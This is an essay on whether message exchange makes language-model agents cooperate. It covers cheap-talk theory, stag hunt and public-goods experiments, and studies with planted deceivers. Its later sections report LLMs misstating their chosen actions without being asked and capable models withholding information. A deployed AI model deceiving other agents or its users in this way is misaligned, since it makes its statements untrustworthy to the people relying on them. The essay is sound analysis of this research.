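# Does communication between AI agents produce cooperation? Open channels, deception and blackouts

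## What communication can do between agents with their own goals

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Agents increasingly share an environment with other agents, where they bargain, divide up work, draw on the same resources or act for rival owners. They can often exchange messages before they act, over a channel such as a broadcast, a private note or a shared board. These messages might produce cooperation, meaning that each agent chooses the action that benefits the group if the others choose it too.

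Economists studied this question in people long before language models existed. They use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind no one and leave the payoffs unchanged. Such messages can still matter, because a listener who believes them acts differently, and the listener's actions affect the speaker. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of the theory, rejects two opposing views held by economists: that no one has a reason to tell the truth in cheap talk, and that cheap talk will lead players to the best available stable outcome. Whether it leads to cooperation depends on what each side would gain by lying, whether the players will meet again and what the messages are about.

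Communication can even reduce cooperation. In the experiment reported in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers made public statements before playing a repeated game in which each was tempted to exploit the other. Some forms of communication did not increase efficient play and sometimes reduced it. To the experimenters' surprise, cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action.

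### Two games

In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if everyone does it, but risky if someone may not. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

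If Calliope hunts stag, Artemis earns 9 by joining her and 8 by catching rabbits. If Calliope catches rabbits, Artemis earns 0 by hunting stag and 7 by catching rabbits. So each hunter wants to match the other, and the game has two equilibria in which neither hunter randomises, one where both hunt stag and one where both catch rabbits. In each equilibrium, neither hunter gains by changing her choice alone. Both prefer the stag equilibrium, but reaching it takes a lot of trust. If p is the probability that Calliope hunts stag, Artemis expects 9p from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, from rabbits, so stag is the better choice only when p is above 7/8.

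Suppose Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her, Calliope's best reply is to hunt stag, and if Artemis expects that reply, stag is her best choice too. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing because the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. An announcement that raises p from one half to nine tenths therefore moves both hunters from rabbits to stag without changing the payoffs.

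Talk can help here, but it isn't guaranteed to. There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which everyone ignores every message. The game theorist Robert Aumann also objected that Artemis would want Calliope to believe her even if she were planning to catch rabbits. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this objection has force, but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work on a joint project.

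| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Low effort earns Susan 8 instead of 7 if Roberto works hard, and 6 instead of 5 if he does not. High effort is therefore a dominated action, meaning that it earns her less whatever Roberto does. The same holds for Roberto, so if they play only once, the only equilibrium is for both to choose low effort and earn 6 each, although both would prefer the 7 each they would earn by working hard.

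Suppose Susan promises high effort. If Roberto doubts her, nothing changes. If he believes her completely, he compares 7 with 8 and still chooses low effort. Susan faces the same comparison, whatever she thinks he believes. Her promise may change his beliefs, but no belief makes high effort the better choice for either of them. Talk can help players choose between equilibria, but it cannot by itself make a dominated action worth taking.

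This difference matters a lot for safety commitments, which are promises to accept a disadvantage or delay for the sake of safety, often on condition that rivals do the same. If each AI developer would rather be careful as long as the others are, the developers are in a stag hunt, and exchanging assurances may be enough to keep them all careful. But assurances alone should not change what developers do if they face the choice only once and each gains by cutting corners whatever the others do. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which game the developers are in, and the developers themselves may disagree.

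### When the game repeats

Talk can help in the dilemma once the game is repeated. Suppose that after every round Susan and Roberto play again with probability δ, and that both follow a trigger rule of choosing high effort until somebody slacks and low effort from then on. Keeping to the rule earns 7 a round, an expected total of 7/(1 − δ). Slacking earns 8 once and 6 in every later round, an expected total of 8 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that keeping to the rule earns at least as much when 7 ≥ 8 − 2δ, which means δ must be at least 1/2. Slacking gains 1 today and loses 1 in each later round, so it is worthwhile only if the players expect less than one further round.

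Permanent low effort is still an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to try. With enough repetition, the dilemma therefore has both good and bad equilibria, as a stag hunt does, and messages can again help players settle on a good one. This only works if the game has no known last round. If both players know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

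Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran a laboratory experiment that fits this account well. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Mutual cooperation paid 30 each and mutual defection 17 each, while a lone defector earned 37 and the partner got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. By the same calculation as above, the threshold for these payoffs is (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 35%. The chance of another round was well above that, so cooperation and defection were both possible equilibria. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% with one chat before the first round. Letting them chat before every round added less than one percentage point. Anwar and Georgalos think this is probably because the chatbot opened cooperatively and rarely defected first, so there was no breakdown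 in cooperation for later chats to repair.

### Kinds of message

Most of the messages so far have announced an intention, such as "I will hunt stag." Messages can also serve other purposes, and what makes them believable differs from case to case.

Some messages report a fact only the sender knows. Farrell and Rabin imagine an applicant who knows her own ability and an employer with two jobs to fill, one demanding and one not. If she would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she would claim to be able either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when interests conflict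 only in part, vague reports can remain informative where exact ones cannot.

Players may also agree on a rule for what each will do in situations that have not arisen yet. Examples are the trigger rule and one firm's proposal to another that both cut output and keep prices high. Such a proposal is self-committing if the firms expect to compete for long enough, but a firm that intends to cheat could also make it, since it would like its rival to cut output for a while. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, about one in five of the participants' statements set out such a rule when they could chat only before play, compared with about 3% when they could chat in every round. This is presumably because people who can talk again later have less need to plan ahead.

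A reassurance addresses the other player's fear, which is what keeps a hunter below 7/8. A threat reduces the temptation to defect by attaching a future loss to the present gain. The people in this experiment kept almost all their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats in only about half the cases where the partner defected.

### Cooperation and welfare

Most experiments report how often players cooperate, but cooperation and welfare, the agents' total earnings, can move in opposite directions.

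More cooperation can lower the hunters' total payoff. When both catch rabbits, they earn 14 between them. If a message persuades only Artemis to try for stag, the number of cooperators rises from none to one and the total falls to 8. If each hunts stag with probability p and their choices are independent, the expected total is 16p² − 12p + 14, which is 14 at p = 0, 12 at p = 1/2, and 14 again at p = 3/4. A channel that raised stag hunting from 0% to 70% would therefore greatly increase the cooperation rate but lower the hunters' expected total, unless it also got them to choose stag on the same mornings.

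In Susan and Roberto's dilemma this cannot happen, because the total rises from 12 to 13 to 14 as first one and then both put in high effort. So the same rise in cooperation can affect welfare differently in different games. Welfare in this sense also leaves out everyone who is not playing. Two firms that use communication to agree on high prices raise their own welfare at their customers' expense, which is why competition law restricts such communication.

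### What people do

People do not play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma as theory predicts. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of published experiments on the game and found that a model of pure self-interest usually failed to fit the results. The model's predictions were furthest off on the role of language. Later economists, citing Sally and a review by the psychologist Daniel Balliet, estimated that meeting and talking raise cooperation by about 40 percentage points on average.

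That review, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), pooled 45 effect sizes from experiments comparing cooperation with and without communication. The average effect was d = 1.01, meaning that average cooperation was about one standard deviation higher with communication. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46). If cooperation is normally distributed, the average person who could talk in person cooperated more than about 89% of those who could not communicate, and the average person who could write cooperated more than about 68% of them. Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups, and no significant difference between talk before a repeated game and talk during it. The figure for written messages seems more relevant to software agents, which mostly exchange text.

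A much larger synthesis, *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), had similar results. It assembled 2,340 estimates of cooperation from 229,528 participants, along with 909 comparisons made within single studies. Communication and sanctions (rewards or punishments for behaviour) raised cooperation most. The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* gives the within-study effect of communication as d = 0.46, from 191 comparisons in 76 studies, with a confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.59. This is a fairly precise estimate of the average, but the effect varies widely between settings. The 95% prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new study should fall, runs from −0.69 to 1.62. If effects follow a bell curve, communication would reduce cooperation in roughly one setting in five.

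The same supplement reports that communication helped more where the players' interests conflicted more. Jin and her colleagues measured shared interest with an index that runs from 0 to 1 and is 1/3 in Susan and Roberto's game. For every 0.1 that the index rose, the effect of communication fell by about 0.1. This fits poorly with the reasoning above, which suggests that talk should help most where interests mostly coincide. Part of the explanation may be that people cooperate anyway where cooperation is easy, so talk can add little.

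Another part of the explanation may be that players' real payoffs differ from those in the table. Farrell and Rabin remark that people who play prisoner's dilemmas for moderate stakes behave as if they were in a coordination game, because many want to cooperate if the other player does. Suppose guilt lowers a player's payoff by c when they let down a cooperating partner. Low effort against high effort then earns 8 − c. Once c exceeds 1, joint high effort becomes an equilibrium, while joint low effort remains one. The game is then something like a stag hunt, and a promise can help the players coordinate on high effort.

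Recent evidence on the stag hunt itself is fairly direct. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025), 127 pairs of students were randomly assigned to play 40 rounds online with or without communication. The players did not know the payoffs at the start and had to learn them as they played. Only the pairs that could communicate chose stag together more often as the rounds went on. Communication may have helped them both share what they had learned about the payoffs and agree on what to do. Hallers-Haalboom, Hofstee and colleagues (2025) studied children and students in the same kind of game and found that talk about the rewards improved cooperation, competitive remarks hindered it, and talk unrelated to the game made no difference.

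### From people to language models

The effects of communication on people may not carry over to language models. *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, an experiment on why meeting in person makes people more cooperative, tested three explanations: talk reduces social distance, it lets people judge how cooperative their partner is, and it lets them make promises they would dislike breaking. Promises were an important factor, though not the largest. Each explanation depends on something that a model may lack. Two programs exchanging text have no faces to read. A model trained on human writing has learned how people phrase promises, but only its behaviour can show whether it also treats a promise as a reason to act.

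Repetition is also a weak basis for expecting AI agents to cooperate. In theory, cooperation in a repeated dilemma depends on δ, the chance of another round, and human players respond strongly to it. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly responded to it. Newer models may well respond more, but a model can cooperate often for reasons other than the chance of another round. Anwar and Georgalos's own figures of 49% and 84% don't show whether models respond to δ, because they measure the choices of people who were talking to a model.

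The clearest warning comes from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026). In the study, copies of four small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, played four repeated games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each side before every round. Messages raised joint cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and also raised payoffs. On the surface, this matches the results with human players.

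But one of the four games was Harmony, in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does. Messages should make no difference there, yet they had about as much effect as in the other games. The play without messages suggests why. Across all four games, two of the models, Qwen and Granite, mostly switched mechanically between their two options, and 91.5% of the Qwen agents changed their action after every round. With messages, the share of rounds in which an agent switched fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, averaged over all models and games. It fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and by only 8 for a third model, Falcon. So a good part of the gain in cooperation may have come from messages making erratic players more consistent, rather than from one player persuading another. Lorè and colleagues make the related general point that neither the theory nor the human experiments establish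 what to expect from these agents. Much larger models may not switch back and forth like this, but for them too, a rise in cooperation after messages is not enough to show what the messages did.

### Deception, blackout and fog of war

Everything above assumes that messages arrive and that players can see what the others did. Three disturbances can break these assumptions, and they are easy to confuse because any of them may lead to defection.

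Deception is sending a message meant to create a false belief, such as a promise the sender does not intend to keep. The message arrives exactly as sent, but its content is false. A sender who means a promise but later breaks it under pressure has not deceived anyone in this sense, although the partner may be unable to tell the difference.

In a blackout, some or all messages fail to arrive or stay hidden from some agents. Even if all the agents are honest, they lose information and therefore common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on indefinitely.

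Fog of war means that agents cannot fully observe each other's position or actions, whether or not they can talk. It does harm because agents lose their check on what others say. In an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, whose design Anwar and Georgalos adapted, people saw their partner's action through a signal that was correct at most 90% of the time. Even at 90% accuracy, a player whose partner always cooperated would see at least one false defection over five rounds, the average length of a game, with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Anyone following a strict trigger rule would then start punishing an innocent partner. In that experiment, unlike the one with the chatbot, talking before every round raised cooperation further, mainly because people could return to agreements they had left incomplete.

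The disturbances also feed one another. Fog makes a lie safer to tell, and a blackout gives a defector an excuse.

The nine cases that follow differ in what agents can gain by cooperating, how they can talk, and which of these disturbances they face. They range from a four-player game with one-word messages, through simulated crises and a simulated race between AI companies, to real groups of agents. This range matters because a result from a simple game may not hold in a messier setting.

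## One word each in a four-player stag hunt

The simplest of the nine cases is a stag hunt with one-word messages. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) had groups of four language models play it for three rounds. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10. An agent that hunted hare earned 3, and an agent that hunted stag while anyone else hunted hare earned nothing. In some games, each agent broadcast one non-binding word to the whole group before choosing.

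The main experiment mixed four open-weight models from 2024 (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek). Other groups used models from the same family. Every agent was told to maximise its own score and could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. The mixed groups never cooperated without messages, but often did when agents could send them. Later studies have relied on this result, including one that simulated a race between AI companies.

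### How confident a stag hunter must be

Let q be the probability that all three other agents hunt stag. Hunting stag then earns 10q on average and hunting hare earns 3 for certain, so stag is better only when q is above 0.3.

Hunting stag is worthwhile only if q, the probability that all three other agents hunt stag, exceeds 0.3. If each of them does so independently with probability p, then q = p³, and p has to exceed the cube root of 0.3, which is about 0.67. An agent that gives each of the others a 60% chance of hunting stag expects only 2.2 from joining them and should hunt hare. The required p rises with the size of the group, from 0.3 with two players to 0.87 with ten. A safety commitment that is worthless unless every developer keeps it has the same structure, so each additional developer makes it harder to trust.

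As with the two hunters, a partial rise in cooperation can lower welfare. If every agent hunts stag with probability p, their expected total payoff is 40p⁴ + 12(1 − p). This total is 12 when nobody hunts stag, falls below 12 as p rises, and returns to 12 only when p reaches 0.67.

All of this assumes that the agents choose independently, and similar models probably don't. Same-family groups cooperated 52.2% of the time without any messages, and earned 17.9 each over three rounds. Suppose 52.2% is the share of individual choices that were stag. Hare hunting then accounts for about 4.3 of the 17.9, and the other 13.6 must come from rounds in which all four hunted stag, which would be about 45% of rounds. If the agents had chosen independently, all four would have hunted stag in only 7% of rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from one family behave similarly, perhaps because developers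 trained them in similar ways. An agent whose partners tend to choose as it does needs much less than 67% confidence in each of them, because the chance that all three hunt stag (q) is then not far below the chance that any one of them does (p). Mixed groups are therefore the harder test of what messages can do.

### Two figures for one result

The one-word messages raised cooperation in the mixed groups from 0% to 48.3%, according to the conference paper published in March 2026. A preprint from January has the same figure, but another version of the preprint has 96.7%. For same-family groups with messages, the corresponding figures are 50% and 100%.

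The order of the versions is only partly clear. The lower figure appeared in January and again in March. In June, Lahlou and two new co-authors cited the paper for the higher figure, 96.7%, in a follow-up that adds a deceiver to the game. This makes 96.7% somewhat more likely to be a later correction than an abandoned early number, although they could have copied it from an old draft.

The payoffs are better evidence than the dates. In the version with the higher figures, agents in same-family groups with messages earned 30.0 each over three rounds, with no variation between games. The maximum payoff is 10 per round, so an average of 30.0 is possible only if all four agents hunted stag in every round of every game, which rules out a cooperation rate of 50%.

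Both of the lower figures are also suspicious because they are half of the higher ones, which a counting error could explain. With the channel open, each agent responds twice in a round, once with a word and once with a choice. Dividing the stag choices by all the responses would give a perfectly cooperative group a score of 50%, and it would not affect the scores for games without messages. This is a guess about the cause, but the higher figures look correct.

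If the published 48.3% were the share of independent choices that were stag, the four agents would expect a combined payoff of about 8.4 per round. They would get 12 by all hunting hare and never speaking, so the channel would have done harm. At 96.7%, they would expect about 35.

Even the higher figure may not carry over exactly to a slightly different set-up. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds in games without a deceiver. That is still a large effect if the baseline is zero.

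### Aumann's objection

The agents quickly settled on "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt" early on, and Madmoun and Lahlou think these worked less well because they don't name either of the two actions.

Aumann objected that Artemis would say "stag" even if she had already decided to hunt rabbits, because rabbits earn her 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits too. Calliope would hear "stag" either way, so she learns nothing from it.

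Suppose an agent in the four-player game thinks each of the other three is equally likely to be planning to hunt stag or hare. Those planning to hunt stag always say "stag", and those planning to hunt hare say it with probability h. After hearing "stag", the agent should put the chance that the speaker will hunt stag at 1/(1 + h). If h is 1, which is Aumann's case, the chance stays at one half and the word is uninformative. The chance exceeds 0.67 when h is below about 0.49, so the word can work even if nearly half of the agents planning to hunt hare would lie.

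We can expect h to be low here because a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them towards the stag. Only an agent that plans to hunt stag benefits from influencing what the others believe, and it wants them to believe the truth. The word is still not quite self-signaling in Farrell and Rabin's sense, because a hare hunter is indifferent to what the others believe and so has no reason to be honest either.

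Experiments with people suggest that communication can help much more when the safe choice pays the same whatever the partner does. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), students at the University of Manchester played two-player stag hunts for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In one game the safe choice always paid 800 points, just as hare pays a fixed amount here. Pairs reached the best outcome 2% of the time without announcements and 70% with them. In a second game the safe choice paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 otherwise, which is the situation Aumann had in mind. Announcements raised the rate of the best outcome only from 5.5% to 18.5% in that game. Players announced the cooperative choice about as often in both games, but they followed through 87% of the time in the first and 45% in the second.

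Aumann's objection doesn't always hold, even in the kind of game it was made for. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) let only one player in each pair send a written message. In one game, which had Artemis and Calliope's payoffs multiplied by ten, pairs reached the best outcome in 86% of rounds with a message and 17% without. A habit of keeping one's word doesn't explain this, because in a prisoner's dilemma run the same way, 79% of senders announced cooperation but only about 10% of all choices were cooperative. When Charness made senders choose their action before writing the message, behaviour moved closer to Aumann's prediction. Farrell had suggested this might happen, because a sender who has already chosen rabbits can only be trying to influence the other player, while one who hasn't yet chosen may also be persuading themselves to hunt stag.

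Both conditions made cooperation easier for the four agents, since their safe payoff was constant and they sent their words before they chose. The closest human comparison may be a 1992 experiment that Charness describes, in which the safe choice also paid the same whatever the other player did. In the later rounds, pairs reached the best outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% with a message from one side and 90% with messages from both. The agents' increase from 0% to 96.7% is not far from what people do in a version of the game that makes cooperation easier.

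The payoffs for rival AI developers are probably less favorable to cooperation. A developer that secretly plans to race ahead does better if the others slow down, so, like Artemis, it has a motive to promise caution. The success of "stag" among these four models is weak evidence that rivals would believe such a promise or that the developer would keep it.

The argument that a hare hunter has no reason to lie also depends on language models lying only when they have a reason. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models in two-player games. The model chose an action and wrote a free-form message to the other player, who then chose. Nobody asked the models to deceive, yet all 18 misstated their action in some conditions. They generally did so more often when lying could benefit them, but there were some false messages even in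 a stag hunt where they had nothing to gain by lying. So h is unlikely to be exactly zero for models like these, though the calculation above suggests that it doesn't need to be.

### The instruction to coordinate

A more serious doubt is that an agent following the message-stage prompt thinks about coordinating before it sees anyone else's word. The agent reads that its goal is to "send a message that will help you coordinate with others". It must then consider which word is most likely to signal its intent and convince the others to coordinate.

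The games without messages used a quite different prompt. It included an instruction to weigh "the risk of coordination failure", a phrase missing from the prompts for the games with messages. It also emphasized that the agents choose secretly, and it gave the number of rounds as ten, although the game ran for three. The prompts with messages gave no number of rounds. But the action prompt in the games with messages included a question about whether the words might be a trick, which should make agents more cautious if it has any effect.

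The 0% and 96.7% conditions differ in whether agents exchange words, whether they read an instruction to coordinate, and what hints they get about what to think about. The words alone could account for most of the gap or a fairly small part of it. One test would be to give agents the full message prompt, let each write its word, and then deliver none of them. If cooperation stayed high, the instruction would be the cause. Another would be to keep the channel but ask only for "one word", with no stated purpose. The follow-up by El Mir and colleagues reuses the same instruction, so it can't separate these effects.

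The other half of Madmoun and Lahlou's paper gives some reason to think that wording matters a lot. They tested whether agents could learn to cooperate from a curriculum of simpler games played first. After each game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 read the logs and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which went into every agent's prompt for the next game. Some lessons were bleak, including one that the dominant strategy in short four-player games was to defect from the first round. Agents that went through the full curriculum earned 27.4% less in the final game than agents without lessons. If a few sentences about defection can lower earnings that much, a sentence about coordination could plausibly help produce the stag hunt result.

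The result is still useful to designers who want agents to cooperate, because they can supply both the channel and the instruction, and the combination seems to work in this game. But it isn't good evidence that agents with a channel and no encouragement to coordinate would choose to hunt the stag.

### More cooperation and lower earnings

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested the effect of messages on the final game in the curriculum, a public goods game with punishment. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a common pot. The pot is multiplied and then split equally among the players, regardless of who contributed. The players then see what everyone contributed and can spend tokens to punish one another, with each token spent taking three from its target. Under the rules, the game lasts ten rounds.

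With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions, the usual measure of cooperation, from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell by about 31%, from 184.4 to 127.5.

Each token in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, or 0.4 for each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. If players contribute a share r of their endowment and nobody punishes, each earns 20 + 12r tokens per round. Over ten rounds that is about 258 at the lower contribution rate and 285 at the higher one. The agents earned 73 less than this without messages and 158 less with them, and under the rules only punishment could account for the difference.

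| Tokens per player over ten rounds | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected from contributions alone | 257.6 | 285.2 |
| Actual earnings | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| Implied loss to punishment | 73.2 | 157.7 |

Each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. The implied spending on punishment therefore rose from about 18 tokens per player without messages to about 39 with them. With messages, each player gained roughly 28 tokens from higher contributions but lost roughly 85 to extra punishment. With or without messages, the agents would have done better by keeping their 20 tokens each round and not punishing one another, which would have earned them 200 each.

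It is less certain why messages would lead to more punishment. Talking may have given the agents a shared standard and a reason to punish anyone who fell short of it. But the punishment didn't always seem to target low contributors. One Qwen agent in the curriculum experiment's control group contributed nothing in the last round, explaining that others had punished it heavily even though it had given about as much as the average.

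At a multiplier of 4.0, cooperation and earnings no longer conflict. Each token contributed returns one token to every player, including the contributor, who therefore loses nothing by giving. If everyone contributes fully, each player earns 80 per round instead of 20, compared with 32 at the lower multiplier. Players have little reason to free-ride, so there should be few free riders to punish, and the gains are large enough to absorb some punishment. In games with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, messages raised cooperation from 0% to 100% and average earnings from 192.1 to 480.0. These models differ from the four in the stag hunt, so the multiplier may not fully explain the better outcome.

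The OpenAI models contributed very little without messages, which is odd because contributing was free. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports a similar result from eight models that were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help without lowering their own payoff. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, against 50% for the weaker o3-mini, and several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. When an agent earns the same whether or not it helps, its payoff gives it no reason to do either, and a message may be enough to make it help.

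The figure of 480.0, however, does not match ten rounds of full contributions, which would earn each player 800 at this multiplier. Six rounds would earn exactly 480. "100% cooperation" may only mean that every contribution passed some cut-off, in which case ten rounds with contributions of a little over nine tokens would also give 480. But if the games with messages stopped after six rounds while the others ran for ten, and the same was true at the multiplier of 1.6, then earnings at 1.6 would have been about 21 per round with messages and 18 without, and the loss of welfare would be an artefact of shorter games. The stated rules do not suggest this, so a real loss is the more natural reading, but it would be worth checking the game logs before relying heavily on it.

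## The same stag hunt with a deceiver or with hidden messages

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, no agent had a reason to lie and every agent could read every word. El Mir and colleagues kept the payoffs and the one-word messages. In some games they added a deceiver that said "stag" and hunted hare. In others they added no deceiver but let each agent see only some of the others' words.

Each condition had 20 games of five rounds. The main group again consisted of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, and two other groups swapped in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model kept the same seat throughout and ran at temperature zero, where the same prompt nearly always gets the same answer. Without a deceiver, the 20 games are therefore closer to one game repeated 20 times than to 20 separate tests. The reported margins of error don't cover how much a slightly different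 prompt would have changed the outcome, which matters a lot for the hidden messages.

### A planted deceiver

The deceiver is a short script that replaces one of the four models, chosen at random at the start of each game. It broadcasts "stag" in every round and then hunts hare. Computer scientists call such a component Byzantine, after a classic problem about treacherous generals.

With one deceiver in the group, the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag fell from 77% to 0%. This was inevitable, because the deceiver is a script that never hunts stag and a single hare hunter makes the hunt fail. The figure would also be 0% if the script announced "hare" or kept quiet, so it isn't evidence about deception. The lie can only affect what the other three agents do.

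| Share of the other agents hunting stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deceiver | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One deceiver | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two deceivers | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One deceiver that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Almost every agent believed the deceiver in round 1, and more than half had stopped hunting stag by round 2. The group couldn't restore cooperation while the scripted deceiver was in it, and the best anyone could do was hunt hare and earn 3. El Mir and colleagues describe the group as failing to adapt because it never gets cooperation back, but the drop from 98% to 43% mostly reflects good judgement. Trying stag again in round 2 may be defensible, since stag is worthwhile if there is a 30% chance that all three others hunt it. It is much harder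 to defend the 38% who were still hunting stag in round 5, after four betrayals in a row.

In these games, an agent gave up 3 points each time it chose stag. Over five rounds, the average agent gave up about 7.5 of the 15 points it could have earned from hare. It lost about 2.9 of those in round 1, when it had only messages to judge by, and the rest in later rounds, when the history in its prompt showed what the deceiver had done. El Mir and colleagues didn't run games with a scripted player that hunts hare and says so, which would show how much of each loss the lie caused.

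The complete collapse of group cooperation depends on the unanimity rule. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, ran a stag hunt with five agents in which three stag hunters were enough. Their simulator secretly inverted the choices of some agents. When one of these agents chose stag, the simulator showed the others a choice of hare with a made-up justification, and counted the agent as a hare hunter. With one of the five agents inverted, the hunt still succeeded in 97% of rounds.

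With four inverted agents, the group succeeded in only 12% of rounds. The agents' original choices would have been enough for success in 78% of rounds, so most of the collapse came from the inversion itself. If all five choose stag, inverting two of them leaves three stag hunters, which is just enough, but inverting three leaves too few. The agents' own willingness to hunt stag declined much more gradually. The prompt told them to help the group coordinate, which probably made them more persistent than self-interested agents.

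This suggests that the terms of a safety commitment matter as much as the honesty of the parties. Any developer can end a commitment that lapses as soon as one of them breaks it. If the benefits arrive once most developers comply, the commitment can survive one developer cheating, but each may then hope to be the one that cheats while the others comply.

### Models that stop cooperating and models that persist

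El Mir and colleagues call a model defection-prone if, in more than half of its games, it hunted hare in every round after the first betrayal. They call the other models cooperation-persistent. In the main group, Mixtral hunted only hare after the first betrayal in all 13 of its games with a deceiver, DeepSeek in all 19, Qwen in 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13.

The defection-prone models, Mixtral and DeepSeek, earned 2.42 points a round, and the persistent ones, Qwen and Llama, earned 0.45. Hunting hare earned 3 points in these games and hunting stag earned nothing, so the payoffs show how often the agents chose hare. An agent that trusts the deceiver once and then hunts hare four times earns 12 points in five rounds, or 2.4 a round, almost exactly what Mixtral and DeepSeek earned. Qwen and Llama hunted hare in only 15% of rounds.

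El Mir and colleagues call this gap an "alignment tax" and worry that training models to be cooperative makes them easy to exploit. That seems too strong, because persisting didn't benefit anyone here, not even the deceiver, which earned 3 whatever the others did. Mixtral and DeepSeek were also about as willing to hunt stag in round 1 as Qwen and Llama. The models differed in how they responded to the record of earlier rounds. Betrayal comes up in 88% to 92% of the written reasoning of Mixtral and Claude Sonnet, but in only 16% to 21% for the persistent models. In one game, Qwen wrote in round 5 that another player had consistently hunted hare, but it took the repeated friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust and hunted stag again.

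A model's type can also vary between groups. In four-player groups, GPT-4o counted as defection-prone in all 27 of its games with a deceiver. In 12 of those it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In one of the 12, it reasoned that the players' different capitalisation of "stag" might point to a lack of coordination. In groups of five and six, GPT-4o switched permanently to hare in only 10 of 27 games, which makes it cooperation-persistent by the same rule. Risk can't easily explain this, because hunting stag takes more confidence in each of the other players as the group grows, from 0.67 with four players to 0.79 with six. The larger groups had different members, including Llama, and that may have mattered. Claude Sonnet also switched less often in larger groups, in 8 of 14 games with six players compared with 17 of 17 with four. Qwen kept its label in every group,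 but in one four-player group it switched in 7 of 15 games, just short of half.

### A deceiver that hunts hare half the time

El Mir and colleagues also tested a deceiver that always says "stag" but hunts hare only half the time, at random. The other agents gave up on it less readily, and about half were still hunting stag in the last round. All four agents hunted stag together in 12% of rounds.

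This deceiver earned 2.64 points a round and the other agents 2.37, which El Mir and colleagues describe as an 11% premium for the deceiver. But it would have earned a guaranteed 3 by hunting hare every time, with or without the lie. It hunted stag in about half of all rounds, and the hunt succeeded in about a quarter of those, so choosing stag earned it around 2.4 a round and pulled its average down. If it had kept its word, it could have expected something like the 8.0 that agents earned in groups without a deceiver. The averages for the deceiver and the other agents in its groups have margins of error of 0.7 to 0.8, so neither the premium nor the deceiver's exact shortfall from 3 is well measured.

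So lying doesn't benefit the liar in this game, and the planted deceiver resembles a saboteur or a faulty machine more than a cheat with payoffs like Artemis's. The experiment can show how models respond to a liar, but not when a model would choose to lie.

### Hidden messages

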